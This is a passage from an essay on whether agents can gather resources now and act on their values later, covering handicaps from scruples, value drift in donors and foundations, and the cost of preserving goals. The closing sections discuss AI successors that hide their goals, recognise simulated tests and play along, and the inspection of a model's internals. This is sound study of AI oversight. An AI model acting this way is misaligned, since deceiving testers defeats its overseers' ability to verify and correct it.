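Ruth's piano is a process value, and so is a wish to govern oneself. Carlsmith's talk distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about, which helps to explain why process values are hard to put off. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard provides the labour, the parents provide the values, and the children are what those values are about. The same structure appears in a common picture of the future, in which AI systems trade and fight on people's behalf and then give them what they have won.

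Carlsmith finds this picture strange and questionable. The picture also leaves out a parent who wants to sit up with a sick child herself, because the labour is part of what matters to her.

A harder case is a town that settles every important question at a public meeting, while its neighbours hand their decisions to AI systems that answer in seconds. The town could do the same and bring back the meetings after the contest. But until then, its people would live under decisions they didn't make. If they lived for centuries, later freedom might make up for this, at least for those who care only about how many free years they have. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no adult should ever have to live under another's orders.

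The town could also let machines decide while keeping the power to overrule or dismiss them. That may be enough for people who want the final say, but not for people who want to make the decisions themselves.

### People who will die before the contest ends

Suppose a woman of seventy needs treatment that would take as many resources as building a new factory. If her country builds the factory instead, in thirty years it will be able to treat a hundred people like her. By then she will be dead, and nothing the country does can compensate her.

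Whether those hundred patients can take her place depends on what the country values. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano describes his own values as roughly aggregative, meaning he thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. On that view, the country should build the factory. People who love this woman would reject the exchange, as would anyone who thinks a country owes its own citizens something it doesn't owe future people.

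Cold storage, which Christiano suggested as a way to protect people from attack, could in principle make it possible to postpone her welfare, but only if someone can revive and cure her later. She would still miss thirty years with the people she knows. Christiano adds that people matter both because others care about them and because they are the source of the values that resources are meant to serve, and that these two reasons are hard to separate. A country that let its present citizens die in order to compete would also lose the people who were going to decide how to use what it won.

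### Harm that comes from competing

Carlsmith also worries that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but he considers this a short trial that covers only a small part of what is possible. Other arrangements could be both more competitive and much worse to live under.

Suppose a company employs a billion digital minds, and minds that feel pain when they make mistakes learn 10% faster. A rival that refuses to use pain falls behind. It can't put off refusing until after the contest, because the suffering happens during it. If the rival used pain and promised its workers long and happy lives afterwards, this would not help any workers it had already deleted.

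An agent that adds up happiness and subtracts suffering can accept the pain of cruel training if it leads to enough happiness later. If the training wins the agent 10% more stars, and the pain cancels 1% of the happiness those stars will support, the total still rises substantially. But an agent that thinks nobody should suffer for the benefit of others can't justify the training this way.

A better solution would be workers that enjoy their work or feel nothing. Bostrom feared a permanent world of unconscious workers, but they would be an ideal temporary workforce for someone whose main concern is suffering. Competing would conflict with that concern only if the most productive minds were also miserable.

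An agent also has to notice when it is causing harm. Carlsmith points out that an agent may gain an advantage over its competitors by never asking whether its methods cause suffering, even if the answer would appal it. That advantage would come from a mistake by the agent's own standards.

### Running costs and single costs

An agent that spends 10% of its income every year on public meetings or painless training grows at only nine tenths the rate of a rival that reinvests everything, and this handicap compounds in a way that a single loss does not.

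In general, suppose the rival doubles its holdings n times while the agent grows at a fraction (1 − c) of the rival's rate. The agent doubles only n(1 − c) times, so its holdings relative to the rival's fall by a factor of

2^(nc)

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives out nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing from one to the other takes about 44 doublings. The table shows how much an agent would have at the end, compared with a rival that started with the same amount.

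| Size of the cost (c) | If it pays once | If it grows that much more slowly for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 22% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2% |

Faster growth doesn't reduce this loss if the agent's handicap is a tenth of the growth rate. The 44 doublings take about six centuries if the rival grows by 5% a year and only 44 years if it doubles every year, but the agent ends up with 5% either way. If the handicap is instead a fixed half a percentage point a year, the agent ends up with about 5% after six centuries but 80% after 44 years.

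Acting on some values looks like a running cost but is closer to a one-time cost. Suppose a country starts by spending 10% of its income on the people now alive, and never raises the sum. Once its income has doubled, the sum is only 5% of it, and after another doubling it is 2.5%. The country's holdings settle at 90% of its rival's, as if it had given up 10% of them once at the start. Looking after a fixed number of people at a fixed standard is therefore cheap in the long run, even if they live forever.

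Providing for people becomes expensive if their number grows with the economy, or if everyone's standard of living has to keep pace with it. Looking after digital workers is likely to be a running cost too, because a company that doubles its output will probably need more of them.

### When travel limits growth

An agent that already uses all the Sun's power has to travel to get more, so its growth no longer doubles at a steady rate. If its scruples make its probes 10% slower, it reaches 0.9 cubed, or 73%, of the volume it could have reached at full speed. That percentage stays the same as long as the agent has room to expand. A faster rival that starts nearby could still enclose it, as the Locusts could enclose slower Eudaimonians.

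Scruples could also delay the launch without making the probes slower. An agent with a 10% handicap completes its 44 doublings about 68 years after a rival that doubles every 14 years. Without a rival, that delay would hardly matter over billions of years of travel. But if both launched from the same solar system at the same speed, the rival would already be at every star the agent reached.

Between these extremes, the effect depends on how far apart the two start. Suppose their homes are a light years apart, their probes travel at nearly the speed of light, and the agent launches t years late. If t is less than a, the agent reaches a fraction

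(1 − t/a)/2

of distant space first. When the homes are 10,000 light years apart, a 68-year delay reduces its share from 50% to 49.7%. At 136 light years the share is 25%, and at 68 or less the agent gets virtually nothing. A handicap that compounds while both sides are growing at home therefore becomes a fixed delay once they start travelling. The delay matters little between distant civilisations, but it can be decisive between groups that leave from the same star.

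### When scruples pay

Scruples have drawbacks, but they can also bring in business. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, pointed out that a blush can embarrass someone by revealing a lie, yet people known to blush have a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), which Collins reviews in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012). Guilt stops people from cheating even when they would gain by it, so others are more willing to trade with them. Anger makes people punish a cheat even at a net loss to themselves, so others are less likely to cheat them.

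A toy model shows how honesty could survive. Suppose bakers pair up to supply a hotel. Two honest partners earn £300 each. If a cheat pairs with an honest baker, the cheat earns £500 and the honest baker earns nothing. Two cheats earn £100 each. An honest baker can pay £60 to find out whether a possible partner is honest.

If more than 80% of bakers are honest, the check isn't worth £60, so honest bakers risk pairing with a cheat, and cheats do well. If fewer than 80% are honest, the check is worth paying for, so honest bakers find each other and keep £240, while cheats can pair only with other cheats. The population settles at about 80% honest. Frank reached a similar result, with honest people and cheats both surviving.

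But if the check costs more than £200, honest bakers always earn less than cheats and eventually disappear. Güth and Kliemt describe a similar condition for companies, whose commitment to behave well can survive market competition only if others can detect it reliably and cheaply enough.

Frank argued that emotions are hard to fake, but Collins has doubts, because many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Cheats may fail mainly because people find them out and spread the word, in which case reputation matters more than emotional signals such as blushing. Collins adds that calculation can sometimes lead to the same behavior as conscience. A selfish person may behave well because others will find out if she doesn't.

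*Emotions as strategic signals* argues more narrowly that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. If this is right, Frank's mechanism is least reliable when people are most tempted to cheat.

Companies can benefit from scruples too. Frank accepts that socially responsible firms may have higher costs, but they can be better than opportunistic rivals at winning the trust of employees, customers and other firms. Some customers prefer such firms even though they know their own purchases are too small to change anything.

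This advantage depends on who has money. When an audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, Carlsmith replied that markets serve people's preferences in proportion to their resources. If AI systems that cared nothing about working conditions did most of the buying, a company would gain little from treating its workers well.

Trust also benefits equals more than the weak. Tom has a reason to be honest with a supplier who can choose other customers, but a company has no such reason to be kind to a digital mind that can't leave or complain. Kindness that nobody knows about also brings no reward. A reader commenting on Frank's *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy* suggested that the people who would return lost money anonymously may be those who donate anonymously, but nobody knows who they are.

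Where being trusted is an advantage, it may not favour good values over others. A pure expander could bind itself to keep its promises if this brought it better partners. But it would then have to follow the same rule as its honest rivals, so those rivals would no longer be at a disadvantage.

### Stopping the unscrupulous

Christiano briefly discusses scruples at the end of his list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. People care about how they acquire resources as well as how much, so an agent without scruples could gain an advantage. If the scruples are strong, he thinks the assumption probably fails "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". Elsewhere he says that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's bad behaviour, because it can stop that behaviour instead.

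A majority with scruples has some time to act. Suppose 99% of resources belong to agents whose scruples slow their growth by 10%, and the other 1% belong to agents with none. Once the unscrupulous agents' resources have doubled 44 times, they hold about 18% of the total. They draw level after about 66 doublings, or 22 if scruples slow growth by 30%.

The majority has to agree on the rule, detect those who break it and be able to enforce it against them. Laws against fraud meet these conditions on Tom's street, because most people dislike fraud and customers complain about it. A law that made every bakery close at noon would let Ruth play the piano without falling behind her competitors. But Ines and Tom have no reason to vote for it, and bakers in the next town could still sell bread all day. Cruelty to digital workers might also be hard to detect.

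The rule must also allow people to enforce it. People who reject all use of force can't stop an armed group that won't stop voluntarily, but people who only reject attacking the innocent can. Even then, enforcement uses resources and requires the kind of power that Carlsmith finds frightening.

Christiano mostly expects these complications to be small, because he thinks people's short-term preferences will usually be compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources, though he says he isn't confident about this. His caution seems reasonable, since the table shows that even a 5% handicap leaves an agent with less than a quarter of its rival's holdings after 44 doublings.

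### Turning a rule into a goal

Tom could restate his rule against lying as the goal of having as few lies in the world as possible. He could then lie during the contest and afterwards spend his winnings on schools and newspapers that make people more honest. If this prevented a thousand lies for every one he told, he would have served the goal well.

Nozick's sheriff example shows what this changes. According to Pomona College's notes, refusing to kill one person to save several would be irrational if rights were goals, such as having the fewest innocent deaths, but makes sense if they are not. By restating his rule, Tom has replaced it with a value that sometimes requires what the rule forbids.

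To find out which value he holds, Tom can ask whether he would tell one lie to stop other people from telling five. If he would, he probably had a goal all along, and he can pursue it later. If he wouldn't, he has a side constraint. He could still describe it as the goal of not lying today himself, but he can't put that goal off until tomorrow.

Whether the other values can be put off also depends on exactly what someone wants. Someone who wants self-governing towns can create them after the contest, unless they want this particular town to govern itself this year. Someone who wants people to be healthy can wait for the factory, but the seventy-year-old woman can't wait that long.

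### How far the replies go

The table applies the three replies to several disadvantages from Carlsmith's talk.

| Disadvantage | Do scruples win partners? | Can a majority protect the value? | Can the agent pursue it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to lie, steal or kill | Yes, if partners can recognise honesty and choose whom to deal with | Yes, if most agents share the rule | Only if the rule was really a goal |
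| Refusing methods that cause suffering | Rarely, if the victims have no power | Yes, if inspectors can detect the suffering | Only if later happiness can make up for it |
| Having to protect fragile humans | Not much | Yes, by deterring attacks on them | Only if people can survive in storage |
| Holding values that are harder to argue for | Perhaps, if listeners trust honest speakers | Partly, though rules against manipulation could become censorship | No, if supporters change their minds before the contest ends |
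| Taking time to reflect and be careful | Yes, if partners avoid reckless agents | Yes, by requiring everyone to be careful | Only if the agent can reverse its mistakes |

Enforcement applies to the most cases but requires the most power. Earning trust requires much less power, but it mainly protects those who have something to offer.

Carlsmith's list doesn't mean that good values will always be behind. An audience member pointed out that some of these disadvantages could affect either side, and Carlsmith agreed that a bad value system might also come with constraints. If Victor thinks baking on Sundays is a sin, Tom may gain more from that than he loses by telling the truth.

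### A rule suspended until victory

A rule against lying applies to each lie at the time someone tells it. Suppose Tom decides to lie until he owns every bakery on the street and then never to lie again. While he lies according to plan, he doesn't hold the rule, even if he says that he still believes in honesty and is only postponing it. He may hope to hold the rule one day.

Suspending a rule differs from breaking it out of weakness. Someone who lies in a panic and is ashamed afterwards can still hold the rule, because she accepts that she should have told the truth, whereas Tom thinks he is doing what he should. Suspending a rule also differs from having a rule with an exception. A soldier who believes that killing is wrong except in war can follow that narrower rule both during the war and after it. If Tom's rule has always been "don't lie unless the bakery is at stake", he hasn't suspended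 anything, but he would start lying again as soon as a new rival opened across the road.

Defenders of accumulate-then-spend may say that the result matters more than all this. If Tom keeps to his plan, the street will eventually have an honest baker, and if he had been honest from the start, it might have had only Victor. Someone who values having honest bakers therefore has a good reason to suspend the rule. But that doesn't help the people Tom deceives on the way. On Nozick's account, the rule exists to protect them, and they can't plan their lives around facts he has hidden from them.

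Suspending a rule also loses most of the trust that might have made the rule worth keeping. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) studied why people care whether someone looks at how much they would sacrifice before doing a good deed. Only those who don't look can be trusted when cooperation matters most. The researchers found that evolution can produce people who cooperate without looking.

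Tom has weighed the cost of honesty and decided to put it off until he wins. If his partners find this out, they will expect him to cheat them whenever enough money is at stake. He therefore can't drop his scruples and still be trusted for them unless he hides the plan, which would be another lie. His partners also have to take his word that he will stop cheating once he has won, although by then he will no longer need them.

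## Whether values survive the years of accumulation

Tom may be sincere when he plans his library but no longer want one by the time he can afford it. The money from the bakery will then go to whatever he wants instead. Accumulate-then-spend therefore depends on the premise of fidelity, which is that his final value lasts through the years he spends gathering resources.

Not every change of values breaks this premise. Suppose Tom visits a hospice at fifty and decides that the town needs nurses more than books. If the younger Tom would have welcomed this, because he wanted to find out what the town needed, he has lost nothing by waiting. Value drift is a change he wouldn't have endorsed beforehand, such as coming to care only about a bigger house.

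Some changes are hard to classify. Over twenty years of business dinners, Tom might hear real arguments that people value books only if they pay for them, and come to believe it. His younger self wanted him to listen to arguments, but might have objected to his hearing them only from people who profited while he kept his money in the business. Tom can't list in advance every argument that ought to convince him. At best, he can ask whether his younger self, who may never have had a view on this, would have approved of the way he changed his mind.

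### When a means becomes an end

John Stuart Mill described one way that final values can change during accumulation in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. But they come to associate it so closely with those things that they want money for its own sake. Mill noticed that the desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desire for what it buys fades.

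He didn't think the process was always bad. He used it to explain how people come to love virtue for its own sake. A baker who is honest at first only to keep his customers may end up honest even when nobody would find out. So the years of accumulation could give Tom good values he didn't start with, as well as weaken the ones he had.

In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the sociologist Georg Simmel argued that the process is hard to avoid because, when a goal is many steps away, people do best to concentrate on the next step as if it were the goal. If Tom daydreams about reading rooms while he negotiates the price of flour, he will probably pay too much. He competes better if he forgets the library for a while. Simmel thought money was the extreme case, because it is a means to almost anything. A miser enjoys the power to buy and avoids the disappointment that a purchase might bring. Flexible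 influence has the same attraction, since using it one way means giving up all the others.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term functional autonomy to describe how a motive can outlive the need it once served. For example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after growing rich on land, and a good workman may keep doing careful work when his income no longer depends on it. Such examples don't show how common the pattern is, and the workman may be motivated by some other reward, such as pride.

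John Maynard Keynes hoped that a whole civilisation could accumulate then spend, honouring greed for a while and then dropping it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading economies would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people might then work about fifteen hours a week. They would be free to treat the love of money as a slightly disgusting illness. Until then, he wrote, "avarice and usury and precaution must be our gods for a little longer still".

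Keynes saw the danger himself. He dreaded how hard it would be for ordinary people to shed such old habits within a few decades. He also mocked the man who always looks ahead, who doesn't love his cat but only its kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever.

Income per head in Britain and the United States has already risen by about as much as Keynes predicted, but full-time employees still work more than twice the hours he expected. They may have come to value work and money for their own sake, as Mill's account would suggest. But they may also want more goods than Keynes imagined, fear for their jobs, or want to keep up with their neighbours, so the failure of his forecast doesn't show that Mill's account explains it.

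### When other people take over

Tom could also keep his values for life and still leave the bakery to people who don't share them. As Christiano pointed out, children and new staff bring their own values.

How fast the original values fade depends on how well each generation chooses the next. Suppose all the first trustees of Tom's fortune want the library, compared with 5% of the general population. Trustees serve for 20 years and look for successors who agree with them, but with each replacement the gap between the board and the population shrinks by a fifth. After n replacements, the share of trustees who want the library is

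5% + 95% × 0.8ⁿ

The library's supporters lose their majority after 80 years. Their share falls to 36% after a century and 15% after two. If the gap shrank by only a twentieth each time, they would keep their majority for nearly three centuries.

Real foundations have departed from what their founders wanted, though it is often unclear by how much. Henry Ford II, whose family's car fortune had funded the Ford Foundation, resigned from its board in 1976. He complained that its work showed little recognition of the capitalism that had created it. But the foundation's charter gave its purpose only as public welfare, so its staff could reasonably say they had followed the charter.

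The art collector Albert Barnes set up a foundation outside Philadelphia in 1922, and its terms required his paintings to stay exactly where they were after his death. In 2004 a judge let the trustees override this wish and move the paintings to the city centre, because they argued that the foundation could not otherwise afford to continue. Defenders of the move say that he mainly wanted to teach people about art, and that more people can now see the paintings.

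The economist Philip Trammell gives an older example in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*. Medieval religious orders often began with strict vows of poverty but had palaces two hundred years later. Reformers then broke away to live simply again, leaving the money with the old order. So a value can revive after its supporters have lost the resources they gathered for it.

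Trustees can also follow their instructions exactly and still fail the founder. ScotsCare, a charity set up centuries ago to help poor Scots in London, still exists, but it may now have more money than those people need. Trammell notes that we can't be sure whether the founder cared about Scots in particular or had just picked a pressing problem of the day. If the founder had just picked a pressing problem, the trustees are still funding the chosen cause even though it no longer serves the founder's underlying goal.

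### Selection inside an agent

Parts of an agent can also compete with each other. Suppose Tom's trust starts with two departments of equal size, one to run the bakeries and one to plan the library, and each department's budget depends on how much money it brings in. If the bakery budget grows by 8% a year and the library budget by 2%, the library department has about 5% of the total after fifty years. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. But bakery managers will then control most promotions, and when the trust is due to sell the ovens, they will be deciding whether to abolish their own jobs.

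Something similar can happen within one person. If Ines gets money and praise for watching her costs, she will do more of it. Nothing rewards her for thinking about the sea, so by sixty she may be excellent at accounting but no longer know how to enjoy an idle afternoon on deck.

Carlsmith suggests that valuing growth for its own sake brings a slight advantage, and that applies here too. If Tom were a perfect planner, valuing growth this way would add nothing during the contest, because he already has every reason to gather as much as he can. But it helps an agent that gets tired or starts to doubt the plan. Someone who loves the bakery gets up at four without having to remind himself of the library. Such an agent also has an advantage when spending begins, because it has no wish to stop growing.

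### How often people and institutions drift

Members of the effective altruism movement try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many commit to it for life. In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, Savoie (2018) followed up on 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. Of the 16 who had been giving about half their income or making an equivalent effort, 9 still were. Of the 22 who had been at about 10%, 8 still were. Across both groups, that is a loss of roughly 15% a year. Most of those he spoke to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Many had since started work, moved to another city, married or had children.

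The sample consisted of one man's acquaintances, and he judged their commitment himself. He later said that about three quarters of those who left the 50% group had moved down to 10%, so they were still giving. The more committed group lost fewer people, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The count also measures what people did rather than what they valued. *Concrete Ways to Reduce Risks of Value Drift and Lifestyle Drift* distinguishes changes in motivation from changes in circumstances that make the old values harder to act on. For example, a new parent who stops giving may start again when the children leave home. Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members for *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, and most reported no significant drift. The others mentioned losing touch with the community, competing values and burnout. People who have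 left a movement are harder to find for interviews, so the sample probably understates how common drift is.

Much larger numbers come from Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge 10% of their income to charity. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, used up to ten years of its records to estimate the share of pledgers who report a donation t years after pledging:

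27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ

The share falls by about half in five years, from 59% to 29%, which is close to what Savoie found. If people kept leaving at the same average rate, it would halve again by the tenth year, but according to the formula it hardly changes.

Pledgers don't have to report their gifts, so some who recorded nothing may have given. Of 48 such people who answered a survey, 28 said they had donated to highly effective charities in 2023. But only about a tenth of those asked had answered. Whitfield followed up with 50 who hadn't, and the six who said how much they had given all said zero. Most who replied to the follow-up said they meant to give in future or had lacked income, so again they may have kept the value without acting on it.

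A cause can also lose most of its supporters and still keep its funding. An earlier evaluation by the same organisation found that those who stayed increased their giving by more than the amount lost from those who left. Whitfield did not find this among more recent pledgers.

Losses may slow because the least committed people leave first. Suppose half of a group's members each have a 4% chance of losing their commitment every year, and the other half never lose it. The group starts by losing 2% a year, but 56% of its members are still committed after 50 years, compared with 36% if everyone had the same 2% risk every year. A commenter on Savoie's post described a small group that fits this pattern. About three quarters of the 17 people who had worked on a leading organisation in the movement in 2011 were still highly dedicated after six and a half years. Two years later the commenter saw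 almost no further change, though others pointed out that one person had since left and another had come back.

### Drift as a risk to savings

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that patient funders, who might save for centuries, often do best to invest everything for long periods while impatient ones spend. To judge whether such plans are realistic, Trammell looked briefly at institutions from the past thousand years that had fairly clear values and were meant to last. He put their combined risk of value drift and seizure at about 0.5% a year, which implies an average of about 200 years before one or the other happened.

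He called this figure very tentative and had not written up the evidence. He left out family trusts, which had done badly, because he thought a large charitable foundation would not resemble one. Institutions that failed early also leave fewer records, so the true rate may be higher.

The table shows how many commitments would survive if the yearly risk stayed constant.

| Risk per year | Left after 50 years | Left after 200 years | Left after 1,000 years |
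|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 2% | one in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Value drift is one part of the hazard rate, and at these levels it doesn't make saving pointless. At a return of 5%, $1,000 grows to about $131,000 in a century. With a drift risk of 0.5% a year, the expected amount still held by someone with the original values is about $80,000, and with a risk of 2% it is about $17,000. But at 15% a year, the rate at which Savoie's contacts seemed to drift, the risk would outpace any ordinary return. Someone with that risk would do better to give at once or hand the savings to somebody more reliable.

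Even at the lowest rate in the table, practically no Eudaimonian colony would still have its original values after a ten-billion-year race through space.

### Which drifters stay in the contest

The direction in which values drift matters as much as the speed. The people in Savoie's count seem mostly to have drifted towards ordinary life, including weddings and houses, whereas Mill's miser drifted towards accumulation. In a contest over resources, someone who comes to prefer comfort spends more and loses share, while the miser keeps his share.

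Suppose many families have equal fortunes that grow by 5% a year, and all plan to spend the money on something worthwhile in the distant future. Each year, 1% of the families still loyal to their plan start spending half their income on comfort. Another 0.1% come to love money for its own sake and keep saving forever. Families that change never change back.

After a century, the loyal families still have about 57% of the wealth and the hoarders about 10%. After 500 years, the hoarders are only about 9% of the families but have about 93% of the wealth. The hoarders' wealth never grew faster than the loyal families' wealth. Their share rose because other families kept drifting away from their plans, and the ones who drifted towards comfort spent their fortunes.

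This result depends on hoarding being permanent. If hoarders also turned to comfort at 1% a year, after 500 years they would have only about two thirds as much as the families that had stayed loyal. Human families may be closer to this case, since misers' heirs sometimes spend everything. An institution whose rules forbid it to spend is closer to permanent hoarding.

### Binding a later self

People who expect their values to drift can try to limit their future choices. Savoie recommends donor-advised funds, accounts from which money can go only to registered charities, so that a donor who loses interest can't spend it on a bigger house. He also suggests acquiring skills that are useful mainly in charitable work, since a general business career offers more tempting alternatives. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a stronger commitment,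 in which a donor irrevocably gives the money to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose.

These devices only partly protect a donor's original values. A donor-advised fund keeps the money in charity, but a donor who meant to fight malaria can later give it to an opera house instead. An independent foundation prevents the donor from redirecting the money but gives control to trustees and eventually their successors, who may not share the donor's values. Trammell suggests that a rich fund could hire legal scholars to make it easier for people to sue if it abandons its aims, but someone would still have to care enough to sue.

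Binding a trust to its founder's values also prevents those values from improving. The Rhodes scholarships, which Wiblin and colleagues mention as an example of a founder's moral mistakes, excluded women until the 1970s, and a perfectly faithful trust would still exclude them. Trammell counts later generations' better knowledge as a reason to save, since a donor two hundred years ago couldn't have known that bed nets prevent malaria. A trust can use that kind of knowledge without changing its aims, because it concerns only means. But admitting women required a change of values, or at least a willingness to overrule the founder's.

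A founder could allow for this by letting trustees change the aims for good reasons. But the trustees would then decide what counts as a good reason, and they might think their own reasons were good, as Tom's dinner companions all did.

### Agents that copy their goals exactly

Defenders of accumulate-then-spend can reply that most of this evidence concerns human weaknesses. People die, pick up opinions from their friends, and lack the self-control to carry out plans they still believe in. An agent that never aged, couldn't be talked out of its goals and always did what it had decided might not drift at all. The record of 38 activists is very poor evidence about such an agent. If future agents choose their successors' values directly, as Christiano expects, they would also avoid the problem of children and new staff having different values, at least if they never have to hire or merge with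 outsiders.

An agent that copies its goals exactly can still come to treat a means as an end, because its goals can change between one copy and the next. If experience can change what the agent wants, years of success at gathering resources may teach it to want resources for their own sake, and it will then pass that goal on exactly. This wouldn't happen if learning changed only its beliefs and skills. The agent would still have to interpret its goal as the world changed, as ScotsCare's trustees do, and two faithful copies might disagree about what a library is for in a world without books.

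Selection among an agent's copies would continue even if every copy had the same goal and understood it the same way. Suppose a thousand copies of Tom run a thousand bakeries, and the copies that earn the most get to open new branches. They differ in their habits and in their judgement of when to take risks or stop. The copies quickest to find a reason to wait another year keep reinvesting, so they end up running most of the bakeries. All of them want the library, but whenever they vote on building it, most think it is slightly too early. Error correction would not prevent this, because every copy's goal still matches the original.

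## What it costs to preserve a goal

Tom might pay a lawyer every year to make sure that his trust is still committed to building the library. Victor doesn't mind what happens to his money, so he can spend the same sum on another oven. The premise of fidelity is that Tom's expense is negligible. It is part of goal preservation, which is everything an agent does and spends to ensure that its later self, copies and successors keep its final values. An agent that keeps redesigning itself could need far more resources for this than Tom spends on a lawyer.

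### Storing a goal

Copying a goal accurately takes very few resources. Suppose a machine keeps three copies and reads each digit by majority vote. If each copy errs independently with a probability of one in a million, two of them have to err on the same digit before the vote goes wrong. Three different pairs could do this, so the probability is about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

Five copies bring it down to about one in 10¹⁷.

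*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses this kind of error correction to argue that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. (The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) Calculations can go wrong too, but a machine can run each step on several processors and pass on the most common answer. Squaring the number of steps only doubles the number of processors that each step needs.

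This assumes that errors are independent. A meteorite would hit every copy in the same building, so the copies have to be far apart. Finnveden points out that a magnetic disk left untouched for a billion years might lose all its magnetism, and then no error-correcting code could recover the data.

Storing a goal as a written sentence may not be enough to preserve it. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology, for example. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a mind, either a digital copy of a person or an AI that has spent a long time learning what the founder meant. Whenever a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it. ScotsCare's trustees could have asked such a mind whether their founder cared about Scots in particular.

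### Checking a new design

Learning can change an agent's goal even when the goal is stored accurately, especially if the goal is hard to separate from the agent's habits and beliefs, as people's goals seem to be.

Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could keep its goals even if some of its AI systems drifted. It could often reset them to an earlier state that it had tested. Systems that had learned a lot could work under supervisors that had learned less and so had less chance to drift. Before a big decision, the institution could start many fresh copies of a stored mind and give each one the same evidence in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, something other than the evidence would be affecting them. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift this way, though they admit they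 have no argument that rules out every source of it.

Unlike Tom's trust, their institution already dominates the world, so it doesn't have to keep up with anybody. It can use very inefficient checks and refuse to build any AI more capable than the systems that test it. It can forbid philosophy if philosophy seems likely to change its values, and as a last resort it can halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth because that is compatible with complete stagnation.

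A competitor has to adopt better designs about as fast as its rivals do or it loses, and each time it has to check whether the new design still pursues the old goal. Even if it copies the old goal into the new machine, the machine may have learned to act on something else. The new design may also be smarter than its testers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each design only slightly more capable than the last and having several testers examine it together. This may work, but it limits how much a competitor can improve in one step.

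### A goal that does not show yet

An accumulate-then-spend strategy makes these checks harder. A successor that wants the library and one that loves money for its own sake will both run the bakeries as profitably as they can, so Tom can't tell which one he has by watching it work. The shipbuilders and bridge-builders looked alike in the same way before their final year.

He could simulate the day when spending becomes safe and see what the successor does. But a successor that wanted to keep the money might recognise the simulation and play along. Finnveden and colleagues note that some situations are hard to fake and easy to recognise. For example, a successor could wait to see the prime factors of a very large number, because its testers can't calculate them but it can quickly check them by multiplying.

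A more direct method is to inspect the AI's internal workings. If testers can read its reasoning and find it trying to work out whether it is in a test, they have good reason to worry. They might also be able to edit its beliefs so that it thinks the contest is over. Finnveden and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of a complete inspection, assuming that a human-level AI could understand 50,000 of a network's internal settings in 50 days. They calculated that examining all of its own settings would cost between about a hundredth of and a hundred times what it cost to train.

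The resources needed to inspect a new design could fall anywhere in a very wide range. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its resources on training each new design. If inspection takes a hundredth as much as training, it uses 0.1% of the agent's resources, which is close to negligible. If it takes as much as training, it uses 10%, and if it takes a hundred times as much, it would need ten times everything the agent has.

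### Agents that do not mind who succeeds them

One objection to accumulate-then-spend is that, even if agents can see the advantage of waiting, selection may favour those that care less about being succeeded by their own kind. An agent that waits has to make sure its successors share its values. An agent content with any powerful successor can skip this work, so it can try out strange new designs, copy itself freely and send the copies far away without worrying about what they will come to want.

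People already give up opportunities to protect their values. A devout woman may avoid university because she fears for her faith, and a young donor may give his money away now because he doesn't trust himself to do it at fifty. Someone who is comfortable changing her mind can study, travel and invest more freely. Countries that send out colonists similarly risk the colonists' values drifting from their own. Britain lost its American colonies, but the United States later spread the English language around the world.

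Followers of this argument call an agent autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-making", if its actions, whatever their motive, can be expected to increase the number and influence of agents similar to itself. A machine that wants paperclips is autopoietic if it ends up with many powerful successors like itself, and so is a religious order that wins converts. Almost by definition, the most successful autopoietic agents end up controlling the future.

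But selection favors faithful copying when only similar descendants count, because an agent that copies itself carelessly may leave many descendants that have nothing in common with it. Selection should therefore settle on some intermediate level of fidelity, which depends on how much each extra bit of accuracy slows an agent down.

Something like this happens in bacteria. Richard Lenski's laboratory has been growing twelve populations of *E. coli* since 1988, and within 10,000 generations three of them had evolved much higher mutation rates. A cell with faulty DNA repair is more likely to acquire a useful mutation, and the fault then spreads along with the mutation. Later, when easy improvements had presumably become scarcer in one population, mutations that partly restored accurate copying spread there. Bacteria don't have goals to lose, so this shows only that selection doesn't always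 favour the cells that copy their DNA most accurately.

One conjecture is that carelessness is more of an advantage where there is unclaimed territory or an unexplored class of machine. The average agent can multiply there, and whoever moves fastest gains most. It is also harder to predict how a successor will turn out in unfamiliar conditions. Haste gains less in a region that is already full, because the average agent can only replace itself. An agent that insists on careful checks would therefore be at close to its greatest disadvantage in a race into empty space with fast-improving technology.

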